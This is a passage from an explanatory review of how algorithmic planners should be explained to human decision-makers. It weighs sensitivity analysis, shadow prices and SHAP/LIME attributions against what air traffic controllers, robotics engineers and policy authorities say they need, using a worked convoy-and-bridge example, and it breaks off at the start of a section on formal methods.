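# What Human Decision-Makers Need Explained by Algorithmic Planners: Uncertainty, Information Use and Counterfactual Questions

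## Algorithmic planners and the limits of sensitivity analysis

An algorithmic planner is a computer system that proposes a course of action, such as a route, a crew roster, a production schedule or an allocation of hospital beds. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, lists smart energy grids, air traffic control, search and rescue and healthcare among the fields that now use automated planning. Often a decision-maker, who may be a person or an authority, has to accept, change or reject the proposal and is responsible for the results. The decision-maker is usually not the person affected, as when a dispatcher sends an ambulance to a patient.

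A decision-maker who is expected to do more than approve a plan automatically needs some explanation of it. One common explanation is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much an output changes when an input changes. Its simplest form, local sensitivity analysis, varies a single input slightly around its present value. The results take little computation and are enough for some decisions, but they can leave out most of what matters when choosing between two different plans.

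### What a planner takes in and puts out

A planner takes a description of the current state of the world, a set of available actions (each with the conditions it requires and the effects it has), a goal, a measure of cost, and constraints that no acceptable plan may break. It produces a plan, which is a sequence or schedule of actions. Where events may intervene along the way, it may instead produce a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state that could arise. Sometimes it produces neither. Sarwar works on hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuously changing quantities such as speed or water level. Planning problems for these systems are undecidable in general, so when the planner returns no plan, the user cannot tell whether no plan exists or the search failed to find one.

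A predictor does less than a planner. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes a predictor as a function that assigns a label to a given case, and compares it with a planner in an example from telecommunications. A network operator has promised that delay will never exceed 25 milliseconds. The predictor forecasts from recent traffic that delay will break this limit within about twenty minutes, but it doesn't provide a remedy. Other software looks for the likely cause and for a new configuration that meets the requirements, and the planner then works out the steps for moving network resources into place. An engineer can ask which measurements led to the forecast, but will probably also want to know why the plan sends traffic through a particular data centre when another one is closer.

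Planners fall into four main families, which working systems often combine. Symbolic search explores sequences of actions from the present state toward the goal and keeps the best one it finds. Mathematical optimisation represents the decision as a set of unknown quantities, and a solver finds the values that minimise or maximise an objective while satisfying constraints written as equations or inequalities. Both use an explicit model of the problem, so an analyst can change the model and run the planner again.

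A learned policy is a neural network that maps each state directly to an action. Training, often by trial and error in a simulator, adjusts the network until its actions score well. The finished network holds no list of rejected routes that anyone could inspect. Language models write a plan as text in response to a request in ordinary language. They can generate a justification in the same way, but it may not describe how they produced the plan.

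### A convoy and a bridge

A relief convoy must reach a hospital within 100 minutes. The route over the bridge takes 40 minutes, or 160 if the bridge is flooded. The long road takes 90 minutes in any weather. The planner assigns a flood a probability, p, of 0.2 and minimises expected travel time. The expected time over the bridge is 40 + 120p, or 64 minutes, which is less than 90, so the planner recommends the bridge.

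| Route | Time, no flood | Time, flood | Expected time at p = 0.2 | Chance of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 40 min | 160 min | 64 min | 20% |
| Long road | 90 min | 90 min | 90 min | 0% |

The planner does not use the last column in its calculation because its objective is to minimise expected time, which does not depend on the deadline.

Čyras and colleagues use "explanation" to mean details and reasons underlying how a system works and what it outputs, and they sort explanations by the question each one answers. An attributive explanation answers "what led to this outcome?" by pointing to parts of the input or of the system. A contrastive question asks "why A rather than B?", where B is called the foil. In "why the bridge rather than the long road?", the foil is the long road. A counterfactual question asks what would follow, or would have followed, if an action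 or circumstance were different, such as "what would you recommend if p were 0.5?" Contrastive and counterfactual questions overlap, since one way to answer the commander who prefers the long road is to make the planner take it and compare the results. A plan that a planner produces under such an instruction is called a hypothetical plan. Many of the six planning questions listed by Fox, Long and Magazzeni are contrastive.

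The commander also faces two kinds of uncertainty that the figure 0.2 does not distinguish. One is chance in the world. Even if 0.2 is exactly right, studying past floods cannot settle whether the bridge will flood this afternoon. The other is ignorance about the odds. The figure may come from fifty years of river records, or from an official's guess that could as easily have been 0.1 or 0.4. A planner that minimises expected time treats these cases alike. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2 and the expected time by the bridge is still 64 minutes. The difference matters to a commander who could send a scout ahead, because the value of information from scouting depends on how much there is to learn.

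### Slopes and shadow prices

The simplest measure of local sensitivity is a gradient, the slope of an output with respect to each input. The convoy's expected time over the bridge is 40 + 120p minutes, where p is the probability of flooding, so each percentage point of flood risk adds 1.2 minutes. The expected time is 70 minutes at 25% risk and 76 minutes at 30%.

But the planner outputs both a time and a recommendation, and the slope of 1.2 applies only to the time. The recommendation stays the same as p rises through 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4, then switches to the long road when 40 + 120p equals 90, at p = 50/120, or about 0.417. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the switching point, where it is undefined. A commander who hears "each extra point of risk adds 1.2 minutes" learns how risk affects travel time, but not how close the recommendation is to changing.

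Linear programming has long had a more careful version of this analysis. A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the objective and every constraint are weighted sums of the unknown quantities. Its solver returns the best solution and a shadow price for each constraint, which is the rate at which the objective changes per unit increase in the constraint's limit. A textbook chapter by the software company AIMMS (2018) gives the example of a factory that makes plain and Mexican potato chips and has 345 minutes of slicing, 480 of frying and 330 of packing. The best plan earns $190. It leaves slicing time unused, so another minute of slicing would add nothing, while another minute of frying would add 17 cents and another minute of packing 33 cents. Re-solving the program with 331 minutes of packing gives $190.33, which matches the shadow price.

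That shadow price holds only within a range, which in the chip factory is 270 to 480 packing minutes. Beyond 480, the fryer is the only bottleneck and extra packing time adds no profit. AIMMS adds that the conclusions hold only for small changes, made one at a time. They become ambiguous under degeneracy, which means, roughly, that more constraints meet at the best solution than are needed to determine it, so the shadow prices are no longer unique. AIMMS also calls the applicability of marginal values very limited in integer programs, where some quantities must be whole numbers (crews, vehicles, roads that are open or closed), and does not cover them. This exclusion is awkward for planning, which involves many such either-or choices.

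Even a correct shadow price with a correct range can mislead a manager when the limit it applies to is near the edge of that range. Dimény and Koltai (2020), in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*, show this with three small linear programs. In all three, the limit is 14.5 and its shadow price is 1.04, which is valid up to 15. Above 15, the price falls to 1.00 in one program, which hardly matters, and to 0.43 in another. In the third, the problem becomes infeasible, so no plan exists. A standard sensitivity report is identical for all three, but if 14.5 is a forecast, the manager has a practical reason to know which program is the real one. Two further programs show the same problem with costs and profits. In one of them, crossing the edge of the range brings a new product into the plan, which changes the plan's structure as well as its quantities.

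Degeneracy makes matters worse, because much commercial software then reports something other than what the manager wants to know. *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (2000) attributes this to most packages reporting the range over which a basis, the solver's internal record of which variables are in play, stays optimal. A manager wants the range over which the decision stays optimal, or the price stays the same. These ranges coincide in well-behaved problems but can differ in degenerate ones, and Dimény and Koltai point to a literature on wrong management decisions that followed from mathematically correct figures.

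### Scores for features

Shadow prices require a linear program. For a neural network or any other opaque model, the usual tools are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a single output. LIME and SHAP are the best known, and Čyras and colleagues class both as attributive.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single output of a model while treating the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that matters near this input may not matter elsewhere, and that if the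 model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that the random sampling of altered copies adds further uncertainty.

The result of fitting the convoy planner's recommendation this way would depend on what counts as nearby. If the altered copies have flood probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3, the recommendation is always "bridge" and the flood forecast gets a score of zero. If the range extends to 0.8, the forecast becomes the decisive factor, but neither result includes the number 0.417.

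Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a model's output as the sum of a base value and one score per feature. They require that the base value and scores add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy), that an absent feature gets a score of zero (missingness), and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). Only the Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, meet all three requirements. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature is added to those already known, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting scores SHAP values. The base value is the expected output when no features are known.

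That uniqueness holds only once someone has fixed a value function, the rule for what the model is worth when some features are unknown, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. In the convoy example, the choice of rule can change whether the forecast counts for or against the bridge. Let the output be the bridge's lead over the long road, 90 − (40 + 120p), which is 26 minutes today. For a linear function with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's score as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose only the average flood probability in the planner's background data changes. If that average is 0.1, today's forecast of 0.2 scores −12 minutes and counts against the bridge. If it is 0.3, the same forecast scores +12 and counts in favour. If it is 0.2, the score is zero.

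A commander can make sense of a SHAP value of "+12" after being told that SHAP compares one output with a background distribution, as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) puts it, and does not describe a move from one situation to another. Without that explanation, the value looks like advice.

Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute because they average over every subset of features, about a million subsets for twenty features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the computation is NP-hard in general, so practical tools approximate. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which only one feature is relevant to the prediction, and shows that exact SHAP gives that feature a score of zero and the irrelevant features nonzero scores. Another problem is that planners often use inputs that carry nearly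 the same information, such as a rain gauge and a river gauge. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations with two features of equal effect, their order flipped about half the time. The ranking becomes stable when the effects differ enough.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

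The best-known negative result is more general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. Using the scores from any such method to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing. A test that takes a high score to mean that the output depends on that feature at this input may raise false alarms as often as it finds a real dependence.

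The theorems require the baseline to reach outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It nearly always does, since a typical baseline is a reference input or the whole training set. The theorems also require the class of possible models to include piecewise linear functions, which are made of straight segments joined at kinks. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

In the convoy example, suppose heavy rain raises p to 0.6, so the planner recommends the long road, which takes 90 minutes. The baseline is an ordinary day, with p at 0.2 and an expected time of 64 minutes. Only the flood forecast differs between the two cases, so completeness requires its score to be +26 minutes. The forecast would have the same score for a second planner whose expected time rises steadily by 0.65 minutes per percentage point, from 64 minutes at p = 0.2 to 90 at p = 0.6. If the forecast then fell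 by five points, the second planner's expected time would fall by 3.25 minutes, but the first planner's would stay at 90 because it still recommends the long road at p = 0.55. A commander therefore can't tell from the score whether a five-point drop would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to decide what one wants to know, then run the model repeatedly with the inputs in question and examine the outputs. Once the task is concrete, this can outperform the elaborate methods. For the convoy, it takes one extra run, at p = 0.55.

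The theorems show only that attribution *can* fail for a rich class of models, and a particular model may be well behaved. With a linear model, anyone who has the baseline can recover the slope by dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline. Plain gradients are also reliable for questions about a neighbourhood small enough that the model is nearly linear within it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scores for groups of features, objects that the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues need complicated functions with many segments and offer no way forward. The second objection seems unfair, given their advice to query the model directly. On the first, *Sum-of-Parts* has a more pessimistic result for single features, whose scores fail even on very simple functions once one group of features is correlated. Scores for whole groups can succeed in those cases.

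The assumption about kinks is plausible for planners. The optimal value of a linear program is a piecewise linear function of each limit in it, and the convoy's expected time under the recommended route has a kink at 0.417. An advantage of planners with an explicit model is that someone can nearly always rerun them. An operator can also rerun a learned policy, given access to it and a simulator to test it in, but the output will be an action without a comparison to the alternatives.

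### What no slope contains

Even a perfectly accurate slope contains no information about the hospital's deadline. Suppose the analyst adds the deadline in the most natural form for a linear program, as a requirement that expected time stay below 100 minutes. The bridge's expected time is 64 minutes, so the requirement's shadow price is zero and the deadline appears not to matter. Yet the bridge misses the deadline one time in five. If the hospital can tolerate at most a 10% chance of failure, the bridge is unacceptable no matter how many minutes it saves on average.

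The chance of late arrival also changes abruptly at the switching point. While the planner recommends the bridge, that chance equals p, so it rises to nearly 42% just below the switching point. Above it, the convoy takes the long road and the chance drops to zero. Anyone who extended the local trend upward from p = 0.2 would wrongly expect the chance to keep rising, when a forecast above the switching point leads to a safer plan.

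When a plan has several steps, the measured effect of changing an input depends on what is held fixed. Suppose the convoy has to carry patients back the same way in the evening, with the river still rising. The flood forecast then affects the return trip as well, and a decision in the morning removes options later in the day. A slope for the outward trip alone does not account for these effects. A slope for the whole plan, with the later steps held fixed, does not account for the chance to change those steps after the outward trip. The analyst has to say which slope is being reported, and a bare list of feature scores does not include that information.

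Sensitivity analysis also cannot reveal what the planner's model leaves out. If the planner's data contain no weight limit for the bridge, the analysis cannot test sensitivity to that limit, and the report will not mention it, even as a zero or a warning. The same is true of missing actions. A commander might send half the vehicles each way, so that some supplies are certain to arrive in 90 minutes. A planner whose only actions are "bridge" and "long road" cannot evaluate that plan, and varying p will not reveal it.

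The omission that seems hardest to excuse is the long road, which the planner calculated would take 90 minutes and then rejected. An explanation in terms of inputs ("low flood risk favours the bridge") can be entirely correct without mentioning that this road guaranteed arrival ten minutes before the deadline, an option quite a few commanders would choose.

### Where sensitivity is enough

A slope is the right answer for many decisions. The chip factory manager deciding whether to pay for another twenty minutes of packing needs the 33-cent figure, and at 330 minutes the plan is far from either end of the range in which that figure holds. Small purchases or cuts of a resource that leave the structure of the plan unchanged are common in operations.

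Feature scores are useful for finding faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The scores only had to be roughly right about which words mattered to reveal this flaw in the dataset. Finding it was a job for the people building the model, before anyone had to act on its output.

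Defenders of sensitivity analysis can also fairly blame the report in the convoy example rather than the method. Textbook sensitivity analysis gives both the switching point, where the current plan stops being optimal, and the 26-minute lead, which is how much faster the long road would have to become before the recommendation changed. Reporting both with the slope would help the commander much more than reporting the slope alone, and it would require no new theory.

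Global sensitivity analysis varies inputs across their whole plausible ranges and, in most versions, varies several together. If p rises to 0.35, the bridge takes 82 minutes on average and still beats the long road's 90. If road repairs cut the long road to 80 minutes, the bridge still wins with 64. If both happen, the bridge takes 82 minutes against 80 and the recommendation flips, which an analysis that changed one input at a time would miss. For linear programs, Arsham's *LP Sensitivity Regions* gives a method that handles dependent and simultaneous changes in limits and costs. Dimény and Koltai plot the best achievable value over the entire feasible range of a chosen limit, which reveals sharp drops and changes in slope beyond 15 that their three programs otherwise don't show. Variance-based methods estimate what share of the variation in an output comes from each input and from interactions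 between inputs.

This closes a good part of the gap because it deals with jumps. If the forecaster considers any p between 0.1 and 0.5 equally plausible, a sweep shows that the planner recommends the bridge over 79% of that range, which describes the decision far more accurately than 1.2 minutes per point. If late arrival were added as an output, the sweep would also show the sudden drop from 42% to zero. But someone has to think of tracking late arrival, and someone has to choose the ranges. A range drawn too narrowly around 0.2 hides the switching point as thoroughly as a gradient does. The sweep also can't show the effects of the weight limit or the split convoy until someone who knows about them adds them to the model.

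## Interviews and surveys: what decision-makers ask about a plan

To find out what people want explained about a plan, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed participants a plan and collected their questions. The 15 participants were aged 21 to 39, had no background in planning, and were recruited online and paid £10 each. The researchers' hypothesis was that people who know a planning problem well ask "why" more often than "how" or "what".

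Each participant watched three short animations. In the first, a family of five crosses a river in a boat, with rules about who may sail it. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and in the third, a robot arranges objects on a grid. Participants rewatched each animation until they ran out of questions, and noted the moment that prompted each question. They could ask anything about the first animation, but for the other two they could ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. The study took 44 minutes on average and produced 168 questions, about 11 per person.

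Of these questions, 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" and 5 were "how". The restriction on the second and third videos does not account for this, since 65 of the 67 questions about the unrestricted first video were also "why" questions. Six of the 157 had nothing to do with planning (one participant asked why a pink square had turned green). Krarup and colleagues classed the other 151, or 89.9% of all the questions, as contrastive and about specific decisions in the plan. They sorted them into seven types:

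| Question | Count |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why does the plan use A in this state, rather than action B? | 35 |
| Why is A missing from the plan, rather than included? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a certain time window, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 |
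| Why does A not happen within a certain time window, rather than happening there? | 2 |

The 89.9% depends partly on a coding rule. When a participant asked why an action was in the plan and named no alternative, the researchers supplied the foil "rather than not being used". That rule makes nearly any "why" question about an action contrastive, and Krarup and colleagues say that even the questions about the animation were contrastive. The 35 questions of the second type are better evidence, because the participant had named the action they expected. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter, so they had at least part of another plan in mind.

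Someone who asks a planner "why did the robot move there?" may want a comparison with a plan that omits the move, or may only want to know which later step depends on it. A planner that always assumes the first will sometimes answer the wrong question. Krarup and colleagues retell an old story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton makes a similar mistake. Asked why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that that was where the money was, which explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The question was presumably why he robbed at all.

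The study also can't show whether people want to know about uncertainty or sources. Krarup and colleagues chose simple puzzles and described them in detail because their hypothesis was about people who know the model well. No action in the puzzles could fail and no forecast could be wrong, so the participants, unlike a dispatcher who relies on a river gauge, had no reason to ask how likely the plan was to work or where its data came from. They also didn't have to answer for the result, as a dispatcher would.

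Users' questions also seem to change as they become familiar with a planner. Krarup and colleagues mention an industrial project that used a planner to automate drilling. At first, its users mostly asked about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct. As they came to trust the model, they asked more often about particular actions. The river-crossing study may therefore describe the questions people ask once they already trust a planner's model.

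### Controllers and drone traffic

Air traffic controllers are accountable for the plans they accept. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years of experience, in sessions of 2 to 3.5 hours. They asked each controller to imagine a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system detects a conflict between aircraft and proposes turning one and changing the altitude of another. For each of eleven goals a controller might have in that situation, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether they would need an explanation, and what the explanation should contain.

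All eight wanted explanations to help them write reports, and seven wanted them to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them to learn from the system's solutions, and six to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Half wanted an explanation in each of three other situations: disagreements with the system, small adjustments to its advice, and balancing several objectives. When the advice matched their own view, seven saw no need for an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on demand.

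More surprisingly, five controllers thought explanations unnecessary when they distrusted the system, and one of them said that distrust would make any explanation suspect. This is a difficulty for designers who count on explanations to win over sceptics.

Many of the controllers' questions were about what information the system used. If it gave different advice for two conflicts that looked alike, they wanted to know which factors it had used and whether these included something they had missed. If it put one aircraft ahead of another that was equally urgent, they wanted to know which criterion broke the tie. A controller trying to learn from the system pointed out that its advice might depend on one variable or on a combination of two others, and that nobody could tell which without an explanation.

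Controllers needed short explanations when handling live traffic. One suggested a "Why?" button that shows a line of text or highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar. Another wanted to preview the outcome of accepting the advice, which is a counterfactual question. Others asked for safety thresholds. For reviews after the event, controllers wanted more detail, including pictures and the surrounding traffic.

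Much of what the eight controllers wanted for reports was help with writing their own account of events, so the unanimous result mixes requests to explain a plan with requests for drafting help. They suggested automatic transcripts, visual playback and references to regulations. Two said that the AI could word a report in a way that protected them, and two insisted on keeping their own point of view in it.

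The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5 out of 11, and reports and supervisors came last, with medians of 9.25 and 9.5. Some controllers said these last two goals were more suited to managers or had no direct effect on live operations. With only eight people, the differences in rank were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.098), but they are a good reason not to design a controller's live display around the goal with the most votes for an explanation.

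None of the eleven goals was directly about probabilities. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, included them in a survey of 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts from Europe and China. Their imagined planner steers drones around crewed aircraft near an airport, under human supervision. Participants rated the usefulness of 20 pieces of information it could display, first from written descriptions and then from pictures. These included the proposed route, the planner's goal, limits such as battery range, details of how the planner searches, and the predicted place, time and probability of a loss of separation (two aircraft coming closer than the safety minimum).

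Drone experts tended to find that probability useful, while air traffic controllers cared more about where the aircraft would come closest and how close that would be. One controller said that air traffic control does not work with probabilities, and another said that if the separation looked too small, the priority was to increase it. In the convoy example from the previous section, such a controller might find "if the bridge floods, you will be an hour late" more useful than "there is a 20% chance of missing the deadline". The probability still adds information, because a margin alone doesn't show how likely it is to disappear. The evidence for a difference between the professions is thin. Zou and Borst found no statistically significant difference between the groups in their overall ratings and describe the contrast on single items as minor.

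Both groups rated information about the plan and its consequences above information about the planner's inner workings. One controller wanted to know why the system proposed a route and what its disadvantages were, but not how the system had found the route. Interest in the inner workings rose in the scenario where the planner failed to find any route. Some participants then wanted any information that might help explain the failure, especially the constraints that could have caused it, such as the drone's range.

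Participants rated the display of raw wind speed and direction as the least useful of the constraints, although one drone expert pointed out that strong wind creates critical situations for drones. Zou and Borst suggest showing the areas that a particular drone can't enter because of the wind. A record of the information behind a plan may also need to show what each input means for the route, since a bare list leaves the supervisor to work that out.

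### People who build and tune planners

Engineers can change the planner as well as accept or reject its plans, and their questions reflect that. In *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) studied planners that move many robots or game characters at once without collisions. They interviewed four experts, whose work covered warehouses, mining, construction and computer games, and then surveyed ten more. The responses, with some additions from earlier papers, gave them 23 kinds of question.

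Many of these questions are like the ones Krarup and colleagues collected, such as why a robot took one path when the user expected another. Others concern more than a single plan, so comparing today's plan with one hypothetical plan would not answer them. For example, users might ask why the same area is always congested, why one robot always gets precedence, or why a warehouse needs so many robots.

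Several experts described cascades, in which one robot blocks a path, the robots behind it slow down, and congestion spreads. They wanted an explanation to identify the event that started the cascade. Other possible explanations include wrong or insufficient information, robots that stop because of a technical fault, and robots that move more slowly than planned. In the last two cases, the plan itself may have been good, but the robots did not perform as predicted.

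Some participants asked questions that did not begin with "why", such as how to change a warehouse layout to reduce congestion. Brandao and colleagues define explanations as answers to "why" questions, so they rewrote these. "What should I change about the input to get behaviour X?" became "why did I not get behaviour X?", with the change given in the answer. This loses little information, but it hides that these participants first asked a counterfactual question. The rewriting and the foils that Krarup and colleagues supplied make "why" questions look more dominant than the participants' own words would suggest.

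The experts also described other people who would use explanations. In warehouses, engineers on site may have to keep robots out of an area during repairs, so they need to know which setting will do that. Layout designers could use explanations to decide where to put packing stations, and game designers could use them to find out why characters take unnatural paths. The mining expert thought managers would want to know why a measure they care about is not better, but doubted that people who work beside robots need explanations as urgently as they need robots to move predictably. These accounts of what users need are second-hand, because three of the four interviewees were research scientists or research leads in industry and the fourth was a professor.

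A related survey covered motion planning, which computes how a robot's body and joints should move. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues questioned 29 experts, of whom 26 were doctoral students, postdocs or faculty and only one worked in industry. The answers depended on how the question was worded. Most explanations involving the planner's method, including short time limits and software bugs, came up when the researchers asked why planners typically fail or behave unexpectedly. When they asked which explanations would be useful, many answers concerned the problem itself, such as a cluttered room or an object out of reach. Asking only the first question would therefore have been a poor way to decide which explanations to show users.

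Seven of the 29 wanted explanations they could act on, with hints about what to change to get a desired result. One suggested telling the user that an object must be 2 centimetres closer for the robot to grasp it. This is sensitivity analysis in reverse, starting from the desired output and working out how far an input has to move. In the convoy example, such an explanation would give the switching point of 0.417, not the slope.

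Some experts also wanted to know the cause of a problem when an explanation already told them what change would fix it. In the questionnaire, Brandão and colleagues presented explanations they had generated by changing the problem or the planner's settings until the result changed. In one, the planner had chosen a worse path because of a low time limit, and would have found the better path with more than 30 seconds. Three participants replied that the explanation should include why the better path took longer to find. In another, limits on speed, target position and collisions could not all be satisfied, but the task would be possible without the speed limit and with the target moved 15 centimetres. Three participants wanted to know why the limits conflicted, and two asked how much to reveal, since there could be many such combinations.

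### Setting a policy and applying it

The controllers and engineers in these studies deal with individual plans or with the system that produces them. A public authority may instead decide what the planner should aim for across thousands of cases that it will never see. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) calls such an authority a strategic decision-maker, and the person who reviews each recommendation a practical decision-maker. In its example, a public employment service uses an algorithm to predict each job seeker's chances of finding work and recommend a measure, such as paying for a course. A caseworker makes the final decision, but politicians or senior officials chose the algorithm, perhaps to reduce unemployment while also helping particular groups.

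Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that the authority and the caseworkers need different explanations. The authority needs to know how caseworkers depart from the recommendations, because those departures change the results of its policy. It also needs forecasts of how society will change under the policy, and how uncertain those forecasts are. Caseworkers need to know which goals the authority is pursuing. They also need figures on their colleagues' decisions, because offices can each do well locally and still miss a target for the whole population. Scores for the features behind one job seeker's recommendation would not provide any of this information.

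They support the argument with a simulation on 506 records of Boston housing data, in which the authority gives weights to two fairness goals. If the reviewer may change just 1% of the decisions, a wide range of other weights could have led to the same decisions, so the reviewer partly determines which goals the system serves. Another simulation compared a single policy for everyone with separate choices for two subpopulations. When reviewers pursued the authority's goals within each subpopulation, one fairness measure was better than under the single policy and the other was worse. The simulations establish that a few overrides can obscure a policy's goals, but housing records can't show how often real caseworkers override an algorithm, or why.

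The distinction also affects uncertainty disclosure. Suppose a ministry sends fifty relief convoys on the same day, each over a different bridge with a 20% chance of flooding. It can expect about ten late arrivals. If the floods are independent, the actual number will usually be fairly close to ten. If one river runs under all fifty bridges and floods either all or none of them, there is a 20% chance that all fifty convoys are late and an 80% chance that none is. Each commander faces the same 20% risk in both cases and could reasonably make the same choice. But the ministry needs to plan differently for the two cases, and it can't tell from an explanation of a single route which one it faces.

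Evidence from people who set policy is harder to find. Tschiatschek and colleagues conducted no interviews. Zou and Borst deliberately left policymakers out of their survey, but they suppose that policymakers would need to judge whether a system is trustworthy and reliable enough for real use.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, came closer by asking 24 people with little technical knowledge to decide whether an institution should adopt an algorithmic system. They recruited participants from a job agency and an apartment complex that housed mainly retirees. Each person considered either an algorithm that predicts employment chances or a health wristband for the care of older people. Participants asked questions in two 15-minute phases, and a researcher answered aloud. In the second phase, they could also consult the XAI Question Bank, Liao and colleagues'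 (2020) collection of typical questions from expert users, such as "What kind of output does the system give?"

Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups: data, the system's context, its use and its specifications. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the deployment, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system worked. These people would normally be affected by such systems rather than in charge of them, and neither system is a planner. Still, the task is closer to an authority's choice than a puzzle video is. Someone deciding whether to adopt a system has no particular output to contrast with another, so it makes sense that they ask about data and purpose instead.

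### Which roles ask which questions

The table below sets these findings out by role and counts contrastive questions as counterfactual.

| Role | Uncertainty | Information use | Counterfactual | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay viewers of puzzles (Krarup and colleagues) | No reason to ask | No reason to ask | Nearly all questions | No category |
| Air traffic controllers (Fennedy and colleagues; Zou and Borst) | Safety margins more than probabilities | Factors behind the advice | Why similar conflicts get different advice; preview of accepting it | Not among the goals |
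| Drone experts (Zou and Borst) | Probability of losing separation | Constraints, above all after a failure | Outcomes of the new route more than the old | Effect of wind on the drone |
| Experts on multi-robot planners (Brandao and colleagues) | Faults and delays in execution | Wrong or insufficient information | What to change to get a desired behaviour | Effect of constraints and objectives |
| Motion-planning researchers (Brandão and colleagues) | Role of chance in the search | Unmapped space | What change would make the task possible | Cost weights and settings |
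| People judging adoption (Schmude and colleagues) | No separate category | Data, purpose and context | No separate category | No separate category |
| Policy-setting authority (argued by Tschiatschek and colleagues) | Forecasts of social change | How operators apply the advice | Results if operators depart from it | How far overrides shift the policy's goals |

The people interested in sensitivity are mostly those who can adjust the planner or its settings. The chip factory manager in the previous section, for example, could buy more packing time. A controller with two minutes to accept or reject a plan can't change the cost weights, and so has little use for knowing how sensitive the plan is to them. The other columns are harder to interpret, because an empty cell may only mean that the researchers didn't ask. For example, Fennedy and colleagues gave their controllers eleven goals, and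 Krarup and colleagues gave their participants puzzles without any uncertainty.

### Stated wants and measured needs

People can misjudge what information will help them. In the survey by Zou and Borst, participants changed their ratings after seeing still images of the displays, without any live traffic. Controllers found the information less useful than they had expected in the simple scenario and more useful in the complex one, while drone experts found it less useful in both.

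Participants also preferred less information when there were many drones, because they worried about overload. But heavier traffic brings more potential conflicts, and Zou and Borst suggest that supervisors may need more information then. Settling that disagreement would take a trial that measures how many conflicts supervisors catch with each display, rather than a survey.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide. Participants in the study by Schmude and colleagues became more confident after hearing explanations, yet had difficulty finding information and judging how well they understood it. Fennedy and colleagues began their interviews partly because earlier trials had disappointing results. Controllers in the ARTIMATION project preferred a display with no explanation, and the MAHALO project found no main effect of transparency. Krarup and colleagues ran a second study to test whether contrastive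 answers help users, which their count of 168 questions could not show.

The samples are small as well. If Fennedy and colleagues had drawn their eight controllers at random, a unanimous answer would still be compatible with only 63% of all controllers agreeing, at the usual 95% confidence level. An even split would be compatible with anything from 16% to 84%. They recruited their volunteers online, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 168 puzzle questions came from only 15 people, but the significance test that Krarup and colleagues report treats each question as an independent observation, which gives more weight to participants who asked more questions.

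Both research teams stopped recruiting planning experts for their surveys when new answers became rare. This is a reasonable rule for listing the questions that one group asks, but it does not show that people outside that group, such as warehouse engineers, would ask the same ones. Both teams call for studies with users outside their own field.

Small studies are better at showing that a need exists than at showing how common it is. One controller who can't tell why two similar conflicts received different advice has found a real gap in the explanation, whatever the other seven think. The 89.9% figure deserves more caution. It doesn't justify devoting nine-tenths of the effort to contrastive answers, because the people who supplied the questions were watching puzzles in which nothing could go wrong.

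## Formal methods: answering "why not" and "what if"

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that planning software should be able to answer and describes what a useful answer to each would contain.

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
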